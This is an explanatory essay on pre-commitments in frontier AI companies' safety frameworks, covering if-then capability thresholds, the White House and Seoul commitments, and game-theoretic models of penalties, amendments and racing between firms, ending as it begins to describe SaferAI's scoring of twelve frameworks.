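# Pre-commitment in AI safety frameworks: whether promises made in advance bind companies, inform governments and help customers

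## What a pre-commitment is and what it is supposed to achieve

A pre-commitment is a promise, made before a risk appears, to take a stated action if it does. In AI governance, the word mostly refers to promises by frontier AI companies, the few developers whose general-purpose models are among the most capable in existence. These companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their best models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these frameworks contain promises about what the company will do if a model becomes able to do something dangerous.

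Advocates of pre-commitments expect companies to behave better if they have promised in advance to do so. They also hope governments will find out whether the industry can regulate itself and that businesses building on the models will know what to expect. The obvious worry is that companies can change the promises they set for themselves.

### Promises and their neighbours

A pre-commitment is a promise to take a certain action if a certain condition is met, such as "If a model can do this, we will not release it until that safeguard works." A company that makes one can be caught failing to act. The company might print three other kinds of statement on the same page. "We take catastrophic risk seriously" is a value statement, which hardly anything the company does could contradict. "We expect models to give novices real help with virology within two years" is a forecast, and the company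 breaks no promise if it turns out to be wrong. "We test our models for hacking skills before release" describes current practice without promising to continue it.

It can be hard to tell a pre-commitment from a description of present practice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks commitment by commitment, and counted present-tense descriptions as commitments of the strongest grade, because "we test" in a policy document usually works as a standing promise. That seems right for sentences inside a framework, but it would be too generous to apply the same rule to any corporate document that describes good practices. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, leaves IBM off its list of companies with a framework because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices.

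### The parts of an if-then commitment

Pre-commitments in AI safety usually take the form of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. His worked example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

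The commitment starts with a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. A model crosses it when its advice would give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he describes an actor who probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise, and he suggests that a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. These details matter because a model that crosses the threshold at 10 percent might not cross it if the figure were 50 percent.

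Someone then has to test whether a model has reached the threshold. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give two groups of novices the same basic laboratory equipment, search engines and textbooks, give only one group the model, and see who manages to build a weapon. Karnofsky describes a descending series of substitutes: laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat channel, and question-and-answer tests in chemistry and biology. The cheaper tests are easier than building a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but passing them is only weak evidence that a model has reached it. Once a model passes, the developer must pay for the more expensive studies or act as if the model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky would also leave a buffer by requiring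 the safeguards when the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

The safeguards cover deployment and storage. The developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Either safeguard is of little use without the other, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. Both specify outcomes but not methods, which suits a young field but means that someone must judge whether a given method is good enough. For deployment, Karnofsky suggests red teams, groups that try to defeat the protections and certify them only if the attempts fail.

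If the developer cannot meet these conditions, under the pause commitment it should not deploy or even store the model. Since a company can hardly avoid storing a model it has just trained, this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

Karnofsky's sample commitment does not specify who decides that the threshold has been crossed. He discusses that question separately, under enforcement, where he notes that two companies' policies involved the board or the wider company in key decisions. The omission matters because each earlier part requires a judgement (what counts as "substantial" or "reliably"), and the people who make it normally work for the company that wants to ship the product. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised even the fuller frameworks of five leading companies for still sometimes leaving unclear who had the authority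 to decide.

The last part is the amendment rule. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early general description of such policies, METR asked developers not to make changes in a rushed or opaque way. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, similarly advised firms in its *Issue Brief* to set out a process for updates and any special approvals. Frameworks do change often: Zhu lists nine labelled versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. There is a decent case for this, because a company that could never amend its commitments would be stuck with its first guesses. Karnofsky described the whole enterprise as experimenting and prototyping, and warned that many of today's tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two. But the freedom to amend also lets a company move a threshold because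 it is inconvenient.

Some commitments also include an escape clause. Karnofsky's short version would let a company stop adhering if a rival outside the system came close to building more capable models. He refers readers to a more demanding version that METR had proposed. It requires the company to first exhaust other ways of reducing the danger, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The company must then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe. This disclosure is presumably meant to discourage companies from using the clause.

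### From the White House to Seoul

In the first round of promises, on 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The eight commitments were to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, let outsiders report vulnerabilities, mark AI-generated content, report what their systems can and cannot do, prioritise research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. They named no dangerous capability as a threshold, so there was no point at which a company had to stop. According to the fuller text from the White House, the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

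Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined a series of "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, with stricter precautions at each higher level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that perhaps the policy's most notable feature is the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to build models outpaces its ability to follow the safety procedures. The company stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

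A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, published its general account. It wrote that a good policy should state the capability limits, the protections, the evaluation procedures, the response if protections fall short, and the means of accountability. It also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It edited that passage a month later, after readers worried that METR would seem to hold the opposite view.

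The term "pre-commit" entered official use on 27 October 2023, a few days before the first AI Safety Summit, when the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Under the heading "Pre-commit to specific additional mitigations at each risk threshold", developers would take certain steps only if the agreed safeguards were in place, and would prepare to pause if they were not. They would inform the authorities when a model met a threshold, and again before deployment. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* says thresholds should rest on observations so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It acknowledges that the science of evaluation could not yet supply such observations for every risk. The government had asked companies to publish their policies, and offered this list as a set of options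 that it was neither suggesting nor mandating.

OpenAI followed with a beta version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, the UK and Republic of Korea governments published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations signed: the seven companies from the White House round, plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary pointed out that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them.

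The signatories undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and accepted eight numbered commitments:

- Under the first five they assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds, set out what they will do if a model reaches one, and keep investing in their ability to do all this.
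- The sixth covers internal accountability, with assigned roles and sufficient resources.
- The last two concern openness. Companies report publicly on implementation, and explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The fourth commitment contains the strictest promise. In the extreme, the organisations "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. On its own, this is a strong commitment to pause, made by sixteen organisations to two governments, but the surrounding text weakens it considerably. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and may change its approach as the science evolves if it publishes the change and its reasons. Companies may also withhold commercially sensitive information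 if disclosing it would do harm disproportionate to its benefit to society.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve have published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gave that number in December 2025, and Zhu found the same twelve in September 2026. Going by the dates in Zhu's list, seven of them published their first version between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the time of the French summit, though xAI's was a draft.

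A company can have a safety framework without committing to pause. When only a handful of frameworks existed, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that all of them included a commitment to restrict development or deployment if safeguards were lacking. Of the twelve frameworks METR later tallied, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have both, and Cohere's has neither.

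### Degrees of bindingness

Two companies can publish the same sentence and be bound by it to very different degrees, depending on who received the promise and what that party can do about a breach. From weakest to strongest:

1. An internal plan. Managers can drop it on a Tuesday afternoon and no outsider will know.
2. A public statement, such as Anthropic's first policy. Journalists, employees and rivals can point to a breach, and the company pays in reputation if it pays at all.
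3. A promise to a government, such as the White House and Seoul commitments. There is now a recipient with a memory and other powers, and at Seoul there was a deadline. Both sets of commitments remain voluntary, and neither text contains a penalty.
4. A contract. If a developer writes a safeguard into the terms on which it sells access to a model, the customer may be able to claim damages or walk away. Only the parties can normally enforce it, so the public, which would bear most of a catastrophe, usually cannot.
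5. A statutory duty. Under California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, in the words that METR reproduces.

The ranking covers only the force behind a promise, not its content. A statutory duty to follow its own framework binds a company to very little if the framework is full of "may" and "as appropriate". A precise public statement can be awkward to back out of even if no law enforces it. A promise can also move up the ranking without a change of wording, as happened to the published frameworks of developers that the California law covers.

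### Three claimed benefits

The most ambitious claim for pre-commitments is that companies will comply with them. METR wanted the adoption of such a policy to be a strong and reliable signal of how a developer would react to danger. Karnofsky emphasises preparation more than punishment as the reason a promise would work. A company that knows it will need theft-resistant storage in a few years can start hiring now, and he quotes Anthropic reporting that several of its teams had to expand quickly for this reason. The claim would be supported if a company delayed a model or paid for a safeguard when it would not have done so without the promise. A comparison with a similar rival that had promised nothing would make the case much stronger. The claim would be weakened if a company released a model without the required safeguard, or moved a threshold just before a model reached it, unless better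 science explained the move. Keeping a promise shows little either way if the company gave up nothing to keep it. Both METR and Karnofsky were cautious about this claim, and Karnofsky wrote that one should not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

The second claim is that governments learn from pre-commitments. METR and Karnofsky both hoped that voluntary policies would serve as a trial run for regulation, in which companies discover which tests and safeguards are practical before legislators write them into law. The UK government added that reporting by companies gives the state more visibility into what they are building. For this to work, officials must be able to tell from the record what a company was bound to do and whether it did it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed all twelve frameworks,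 found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle both to predict companies' decisions and to determine whether they have kept their word. This is fairly direct evidence against the claim. Although a plainly visible breach is evidence against the first claim, it may support the second, because it shows the government that self-regulation failed.

Legislation is harder to interpret as evidence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events up to June 2026, found that the more demanding state bills on frontier AI had made little progress, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Either a successful trial run or successful lobbying would produce that pattern.

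The third claim is that pre-commitments help downstream users, the businesses and public bodies that build on or deploy another company's model. It has less backing than the first two. Neither METR nor Karnofsky lists customers among the main beneficiaries, and the UK government gives the point one sentence, noting that shared information lets users make well-informed choices about whether and how to use a system. A hospital or a bank might reasonably want to know when its supplier would restrict or withdraw a model, since a commitment to pause could interrupt its service. The claim would gain support if buyers chose between suppliers based on their frameworks, wrote the frameworks into contracts, or correctly anticipated a restriction. It would lose support if buyers ignored the documents or learned of changes only after the fact. Customers may also have little use for the frameworks, which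 deal with catastrophes, because most worry about accuracy, price and downtime.

No single kind of evidence bears equally on whether pre-commitments bind companies, inform governments and help customers. Theory can show under what conditions a promise to oneself changes behaviour, but not whether those conditions hold at a particular company. The text of a framework shows what the company promised, but not what it did. Scored audits are closer to a measure of conduct, though auditors can credit only what outsiders can see, so a secretive company that keeps its word may score lower than an open one that does not. The best test of compliance is a case in which keeping a commitment went against the company's interests, but such cases are few and companies disclose them selectively. Other industries have decades of experience with self-regulation, though it is debatable whether chemical plants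 resemble AI laboratories. Court and regulatory records show what someone can enforce. Finding out whether a ministry or a customer learned anything from a framework requires evidence about those readers, because a company could comply perfectly without informing them.

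## What theory says about promises made in advance

A company that promises to pause later is relying on its future managers to do something they may not want to do. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the same problem for governments, which economists now call time inconsistency. A government announces the policy that looks best for next year, and people plan around it. Once those plans are in place, a different policy looks best. For example, a government that wants new drugs promises inventors a monopoly, but once someone has invented a drug, patients would be better off if every factory could copy it. Investors who foresee this will not fund the research unless something holds the government to its word. The problem arises even when the government is honest and its goals stay the same, because it can best serve those goals by making the promise beforehand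 and breaking it afterwards. This is why Kydland and Prescott favoured rules over discretion.

Safety frameworks fit this pattern fairly well. A company gets much of the benefit of a pre-commitment early, through goodwill from officials, recruits who care about safety, and perhaps lighter regulation. By the time a model crosses a capability threshold, the company has had most of these benefits, and pausing as promised would mainly harm it. An official who understands this will give the promise less weight from the day the company publishes it.

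In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling observed that a party can gain by giving up options, because the other side must then plan around the options that remain. The usual illustration is a general who burns the bridge behind his army to show the enemy that it will not retreat. This works only if the enemy knows the bridge is gone. A company's promise to pause likewise needs a commitment device, an arrangement that leaves the company worse off if it breaks the promise or makes breaking it impossible, and an audience that knows about the device. Publishing a framework tells people about the promise but does not necessarily give the company a reason to keep it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, concludes that even a willing company cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. That is probably too strong, since a company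 that will need people's trust again has its own reason to keep its word.

Time inconsistency can arise even if managers see their situation clearly. A more ordinary worry is that they will talk themselves into a convenient answer. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that fixing a limit early may prevent such motivated reasoning. Companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that an estimated risk was acceptable, which is harder if they have already defined "acceptable" in writing. The paper makes this argument about risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for instance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The argument seems to carry over to capability thresholds, because a team that has just spent a fortune training a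 model is badly placed to decide how much help with virology the model should be allowed to give.

However, a fixed limit gives the company a new reason to bias the measurement, so committing early protects the decision only if someone also guards against that bias. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low risk estimates, and that the estimates are uncertain enough for a company to reach the number it wants and still look plausible. They suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require more assessors, including outsiders. They also suggest splitting the question between assessors, so that one estimates how much a model helps someone acquire a biological weapon and another estimates how much it helps them release it.

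### What it costs to break a promise, and to amend it

Suppose a company has a finished model that has crossed a capability threshold, but the safeguards it promised are not ready. Waiting for the safeguards would cost the company $400 million. Releasing the model without them would cost it an expected $100 million from accidents and lawsuits. Breaking the promise would therefore save the company an expected $300 million, before any penalty. These figures are invented for illustration.

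Let *q* be the chance that someone detects the breach and *F* the penalty, which might include a fine, lost contracts and the departure of staff. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise if

*q* × *F* > $300 million.

If detection is certain, any penalty above $300 million is enough to deter a premature release. If the chance of detection, *q*, is one in two, the penalty has to exceed $600 million, and if it is one in ten, $3 billion. Better detection can therefore substitute for a heavier penalty, and is often more realistic, because few courts or customers would impose a $3 billion loss for one premature release. Vague wording weakens the promise by lowering *q*.

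If the company can amend its framework for $50 million, which covers the staff time and some bad press, it can remove the promise and then release the model without breaking any commitment.

| Choice | Cost to the company |
|---|---|
| Keep the promise and wait | $400 million |
| Break the promise and release | $100 million + *q* × *F* |
| Amend the promise, then release | $150 million |

Amending is $250 million cheaper than waiting, whatever the penalty for a breach. The company will never pay more to escape its promise than the expected penalty or the cost of amending, whichever is lower, so the cost of amending limits the deterrent effect of any penalty. If a legislature raised *F* from $1 billion to $100 billion, the company would still release the model on the same day. In this example, no penalty can make the company keep its promise unless amending costs more than $300 million.

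A notice period can raise that cost. Suppose the $400 million represents eight months of delay at $50 million a month, and amendments take effect only after *n* months. Amending and then releasing would cost $150 million plus $50 million for each month of notice, which exceeds $400 million when *n* is greater than five. A six-month notice period would therefore hold this company to its promise without any extra fine, as long as the expected penalty for ignoring the notice period exceeded $300 million. Requiring an outside body to approve amendments could have a similar effect if it sometimes refused.

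The $100 million in the example is only the company's own expected loss. It leaves out the public's losses, which might be far larger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of two rivals racing to deploy advanced AI, reaches the related result that rivals deploy too early even when they fully count their own losses from ruin, because each leaves out the other's equal loss.

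If penalties and amendment costs are both high enough, the company will keep any promise it makes, but it may choose not to make one. Suppose the promise brings $60 million in goodwill, and the company sees a 30 percent chance of ending up in the situation above. Then no level of penalty will lead it to both make the promise and keep it. A binding promise would have an expected cost of $90 million, which is 30 percent of $300 million, so the company would decline to make it. If the expected penalty is below $200 million, the company will make the promise but plan to break it and pay if the situation arises, because 30 percent of the penalty is less than the $60 million in goodwill.

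A company that saw only a 10 percent chance of being in that situation would expect a binding promise to cost $30 million, and would accept it. When penalties are heavy, the companies that promise therefore tend to be those that least expect to be tested. The risk of being penalized by mistake also deters companies from promising. If an honest company has a 2 percent chance of an inspector wrongly finding a breach, a $1 billion penalty adds $20 million to the expected cost of promising, and a $10 billion penalty adds $200 million. With the $10 billion penalty, even the company that saw a 10 percent chance would decline.

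Most companies would probably weaken their promises rather than refuse outright to make them. They could set a threshold that they do not expect a model to reach soon, or add phrases such as "where appropriate". A government could make strong promises more valuable to companies, for example by buying only from those with strong frameworks. It could also require companies to publish a framework, as California has, but they could still choose modest terms.

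### Two companies in a race

A company's rivals also affect whether it can realistically keep a promise. In the simplest version, two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race. The numbers measure how well each company does, with A's result first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, so both companies prefer pausing together to racing together. But each gets a point more by racing whether the other pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), so without a promise they both race.

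Suppose A makes an unconditional promise to pause, backed by a penalty so heavy that it will certainly comply. B then gets 3 if it pauses and 4 if it races, so it races. A gets 0, which is worse than if it had promised nothing, and B, which made no promise, keeps advancing the frontier. Anthropic has made a version of this argument against pausing alone.

If A instead promises to pause for as long as B pauses, and to race otherwise, B gets 3 if it pauses and 1 if it races. B therefore pauses, and both companies get 3. A could get 4 by racing once B has paused, so there still has to be a penalty for breaking the promise. But the penalty only has to take more than one point from A, and A no longer risks ending up with 0.

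The conditional promise requires much more verification. To check an unconditional promise, outsiders need to know only what A is doing. With a conditional promise, A must also know what B is doing, and B must believe both that A will pause and that A will notice if B does not. Suppose A detects secret racing by B with probability *d* and responds by racing too. B's expected payoff is 4 − 3*d* if it secretly races and 3 if it pauses, so it pauses only if *d* is above one third. If false alarms lead A to conclude one time in ten that a pausing B is racing, and both then race, B's expected payoff from pausing falls to 2.8 and *d* must exceed 0.4.

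A product launch is easy to observe, but a training run inside a data centre is not, and A most needs to see a rival's progress before launch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same point about countries, which would need verification to be sure that both sides were upholding a slowdown. Promises about how AI systems will behave are even harder to verify. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States might reassure other states, notes that a guarantee about one system may not extend to the successors it helps to build.

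Conditional promises also allow the motivated reasoning that setting thresholds early was meant to prevent. If a company decides for itself whether a rival is racing, it has a ready excuse to break its promise. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in measuring a model's risk against a baseline that includes the systems competitors are expected to build. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

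### Formal models from 2025 and 2026

The four numbers for each company are assumptions, and the 4 for a lone racer is particularly doubtful because it assumes that winning is worth the danger. If racing also carried a serious risk of a disaster that would ruin the racer, that number might be only 2. A would then prefer to pause if B paused (3 against 2) and to race if B raced (1 against 0). It would be stable for both companies to pause or for both to race, and A should pause if it thought B more likely than not to pause. In this version even an unconditional promise works, because once A has credibly paused, B wants to pause too.

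Some company leaders talk as if they were in this second game. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The economics paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and each advance at the frontier risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, a firm continues whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

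If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, the race always ends by the point where, with its rival at the same level, a firm's profits would no longer rise, in percentage terms, by more than the risk of disaster added by a little more technology. A firm can safely stop there because it knows its rival will see that it has stopped and stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. Below a critical speed of detection, one possible outcome is that neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped alone would lose too much ground before its rival responded. Faster detection removes that outcome, but each firm would still like to stop second. The firms always race to disaster if they trust each other too little, that is, if each thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. At intermediate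 levels of trust, better monitoring can do harm at first, because a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop.

In a second paper, firms can slow down and speed up again, which is closer to what a pause commitment envisages. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, add a safety level that rises at a steady rate *g*, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Disaster threatens only when the leading firm's capability is above the safety level. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from a safe starting point:

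- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable, and two firms that start level at the safety line will not keep pace with safety permanently.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and unrestricted racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, where both outcomes are possible. If a firm with a small lead slows to the safe pace until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout, it ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race.

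The model also covers firms that hide their latest capabilities until deployment. In the lowest range no amount of openness produces restraint, and in the highest range restraint is possible even with long secrecy. In the middle range, if the risk is also assumed to stay below a certain limit, restraint lasts only if hidden capabilities come to light within a certain time. The firms hold back without a contract or the threat of a fine, because each will race forever if it sees the other cheat. A published promise could still help in the middle range by letting rivals know which of the two stable outcomes to expect, but it would have to cover internal models as well as released ones.

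Detection may also need to get faster the longer a pause lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that halt frontier development while their stock of computing power keeps growing. The more computing power a cheat has, the sooner it can catch up, which leaves less time to respond. In the worked scenario, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later. After 18.9 months, the response time falls below 6.89 months, and enough monitoring to deter cheating then costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. These dates mean little because the inputs are illustrative, and several are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The mechanism seems sound, though,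 and would also apply to companies whose data centres kept growing while they paused.

There is much less evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found in exploratory analysis that the opponent's behaviour and a player's position in the race affected how safely people played. The experiment did not test promises or monitoring, which the paper lists among important extensions.

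### Voluntary promises with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes promises in a model based on evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of working out the best move. Pairs of players, drawn from a population of 100, race through development for 100 rounds on average. In each round they share a market income of 4. A safe player pays a cost of 1 per round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe player pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5. The first to finish wins 10,000, and players who tie share it. An unsafe winner loses everything with probability *p*, the risk of disaster.

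The prize is so large that it determines most of what the players earn. Two unsafe players split it just as two safe players do, but they finish sooner, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round if they escape disaster. Unsafe play is therefore better for the pair when 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1, where *p* is the risk of disaster, or when the risk is below about 33 percent. But an unsafe player beats a safe one to the whole prize, so against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safe play does better only when the risk is above about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, both players would be better off playing safe, but imitation moves the population towards unsafe play.

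One remedy is to punish unsafe play wherever it occurs. Han and colleagues let a player slow an unsafe opponent down, which also slows the punisher. When punishment slows the opponent a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses unsafe play over much of the range below 33 percent, where the players would do better taking the risk. They call this over-regulation. When punishment slows both players equally, unsafe play remains common in much of the middle range. A regulator who knew the true risk could punish unsafe play only where doing so helped, but nobody knows the true risk early in a technology's life.

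They then let the players make promises. Before the race each may offer to play safe, and the agreement stands only if both accept. Only a player who has accepted and then plays unsafe can be punished, so those who never promise never face a sanction. The model has five types of player:

- those who promise, keep their word and punish cheats
- those who promise and keep their word but leave the punishing to others
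- those who promise and cheat
- those who refuse to promise and play unsafe
- those who refuse to promise but play safe anyway

At low risk, players who openly take risks and refuse to promise come to dominate the population. In the lower part of the middle range, players who promise and punish do best, and at higher risks the population settles on playing safe without promises. Each outcome is the best one for the players at that level of risk, and they reach it without anyone having to measure the risk. The promise is conditional, like the one that worked for company A. Players who were willing to promise will race against anyone who refuses, so refusing brings no advantage in the middle range.

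The results are worse when sanctions are weak. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some players who promise and then cheat survive. Han and colleagues also try an outside institution that slows cheats down without slowing the other player, with similar results. A milder version of the institution's sanction reduces over-regulation when the institution punishes everyone, but it also reduces safety in the middle range. Even the milder sanction is severe by ordinary standards. It takes 0.5 off a cheat's speed, so a cheat moving at 1.5 loses its advantage over a safe rival. The stronger sanction leaves that cheat at half the safe rival's speed.

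This does not support the present frameworks. The promises in the model are agreements between two rivals, either of which can withdraw if the other will not sign, and breaches come to light during the race. A company usually publishes its policy without a matching promise from a rival. The disaster in the model also harms only the company that took the risk. If it also harmed bystanders, unsafe play would stop being desirable at some level below 33 percent, and the freedom to refuse a promise would look much less attractive.

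Heavier penalties are less likely to discourage companies from promising if a company that refuses also loses the assurance that its rivals will behave safely. The company that declined to promise stood to gain only $60 million in goodwill. In Han's race, the reward for promising is that the rival behaves safely too, which may be worth far more.

### The case for flexibility

Even if companies can be made to keep their promises, some promises are not worth keeping. Nobody has much experience with dangerous AI capabilities, and the people who write thresholds in advance know less than the people who will later apply them.

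A capability threshold can be too strict, or it can miss the danger. Koessler and colleagues note that companies setting these thresholds mostly ask whether a capability could cause great harm and pay less attention to how likely that harm is. This can make the thresholds too strict, because malicious actors may never get access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. A threshold can also miss the danger if it concerns the wrong capability, and a company could then keep its promise without protecting anyone.

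Some promises may turn out to be impossible to keep together. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator that promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot overtake. Without safety research, the final model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Reducing the danger enough to meet the cap would take at least 17.2 months at the assumed rate of progress, even with all computing power devoted to safety, and the deadline leaves 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the regulator must break one of the promises, even if it made both sincerely. Nobody has measured that productivity. The figures are again illustrative, but companies that promise both strict safeguards and a place at the frontier may be in much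 the same position.

A related objection is lock-in. A framework that requires a particular filter or test may keep staff working on it after something better has appeared. Fixed rules also encourage companies to follow the wording of a rule rather than its purpose. A team might train a model to score just below a threshold, or test it too lightly to reveal its full ability. One proposal that Gan examines would reserve a minimum share of computing power for safety research. It could be enforced only by checking how a company classifies its work, which might tempt the company to relabel ordinary research as safety research.

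There are decent replies to these objections. Lock-in is mostly a problem for promises about methods. Koessler and colleagues see an advantage in risk thresholds because they fix the acceptable level of harm and leave companies to find the best way of staying below it. Uncertainty can also inform the choice of rule. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) chooses the fixed rule with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most a rule could fall short of what would have been best in hindsight. A rule can also change as knowledge improves if it specifies beforehand what evidence will change it. Gan cites work by Koh and Sanguanmoo in which an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when society is still learning about a technology's dangers.

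Whether flexibility is better than a rigid rule depends on who has the discretion and how often the threshold is wrong. Take the company with the $400 million delay again, and suppose its threshold is right half the time. Releasing the model without safeguards costs society an expected $1 billion when the threshold is right and nothing when it is wrong. A rigid rule costs $400 million every time. If the company decides for itself, it always releases because that is more profitable, at an average cost of $500 million. A well-informed judge with no stake in the launch would order a delay only when the threshold was right, at an average cost of $200 million. If thresholds were right only a third of the time, even the company's free choice would be better than the rigid rule, at an average cost of $333 million. It is hard to know how often thresholds are wrong before a model reaches them.

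Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them while risk estimates remain unreliable. A company that crosses a threshold might notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto, or commission further tests. This is reasonable, but it gives up some of the protection against motivated reasoning that Koessler and colleagues say thresholds provide. If a threshold is only one consideration among many, it will not stop a company that stands to gain $300 million by giving the others more weight. To prevent this, the veto would have to belong to someone outside the company, or at least to someone whose pay does not depend on the launch.

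A framework could also limit amendments to models the company has not yet begun to train. A company that discovers its virology threshold is badly placed could then correct it for the next model but would still have to delay the current one as promised. Sometimes that delay would be pointless, and in the example it would waste $400 million. But the company could no longer escape a promise by rewriting it after seeing the test results.

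## What the frameworks' texts bind companies to do

A company with a loosely worded framework may never need to amend it, because it can do more or less what it likes without breaking a promise. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, tried to measure how much the frameworks' wording leaves open. For *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and gave a written reason for each score.

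### How twelve frameworks scored

The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable), treating them with safeguards, and governance. Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on it. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider". A framework that never mentions a criterion's subject gets 0, and one that covers it in a structured way but leaves important gaps gets 50.

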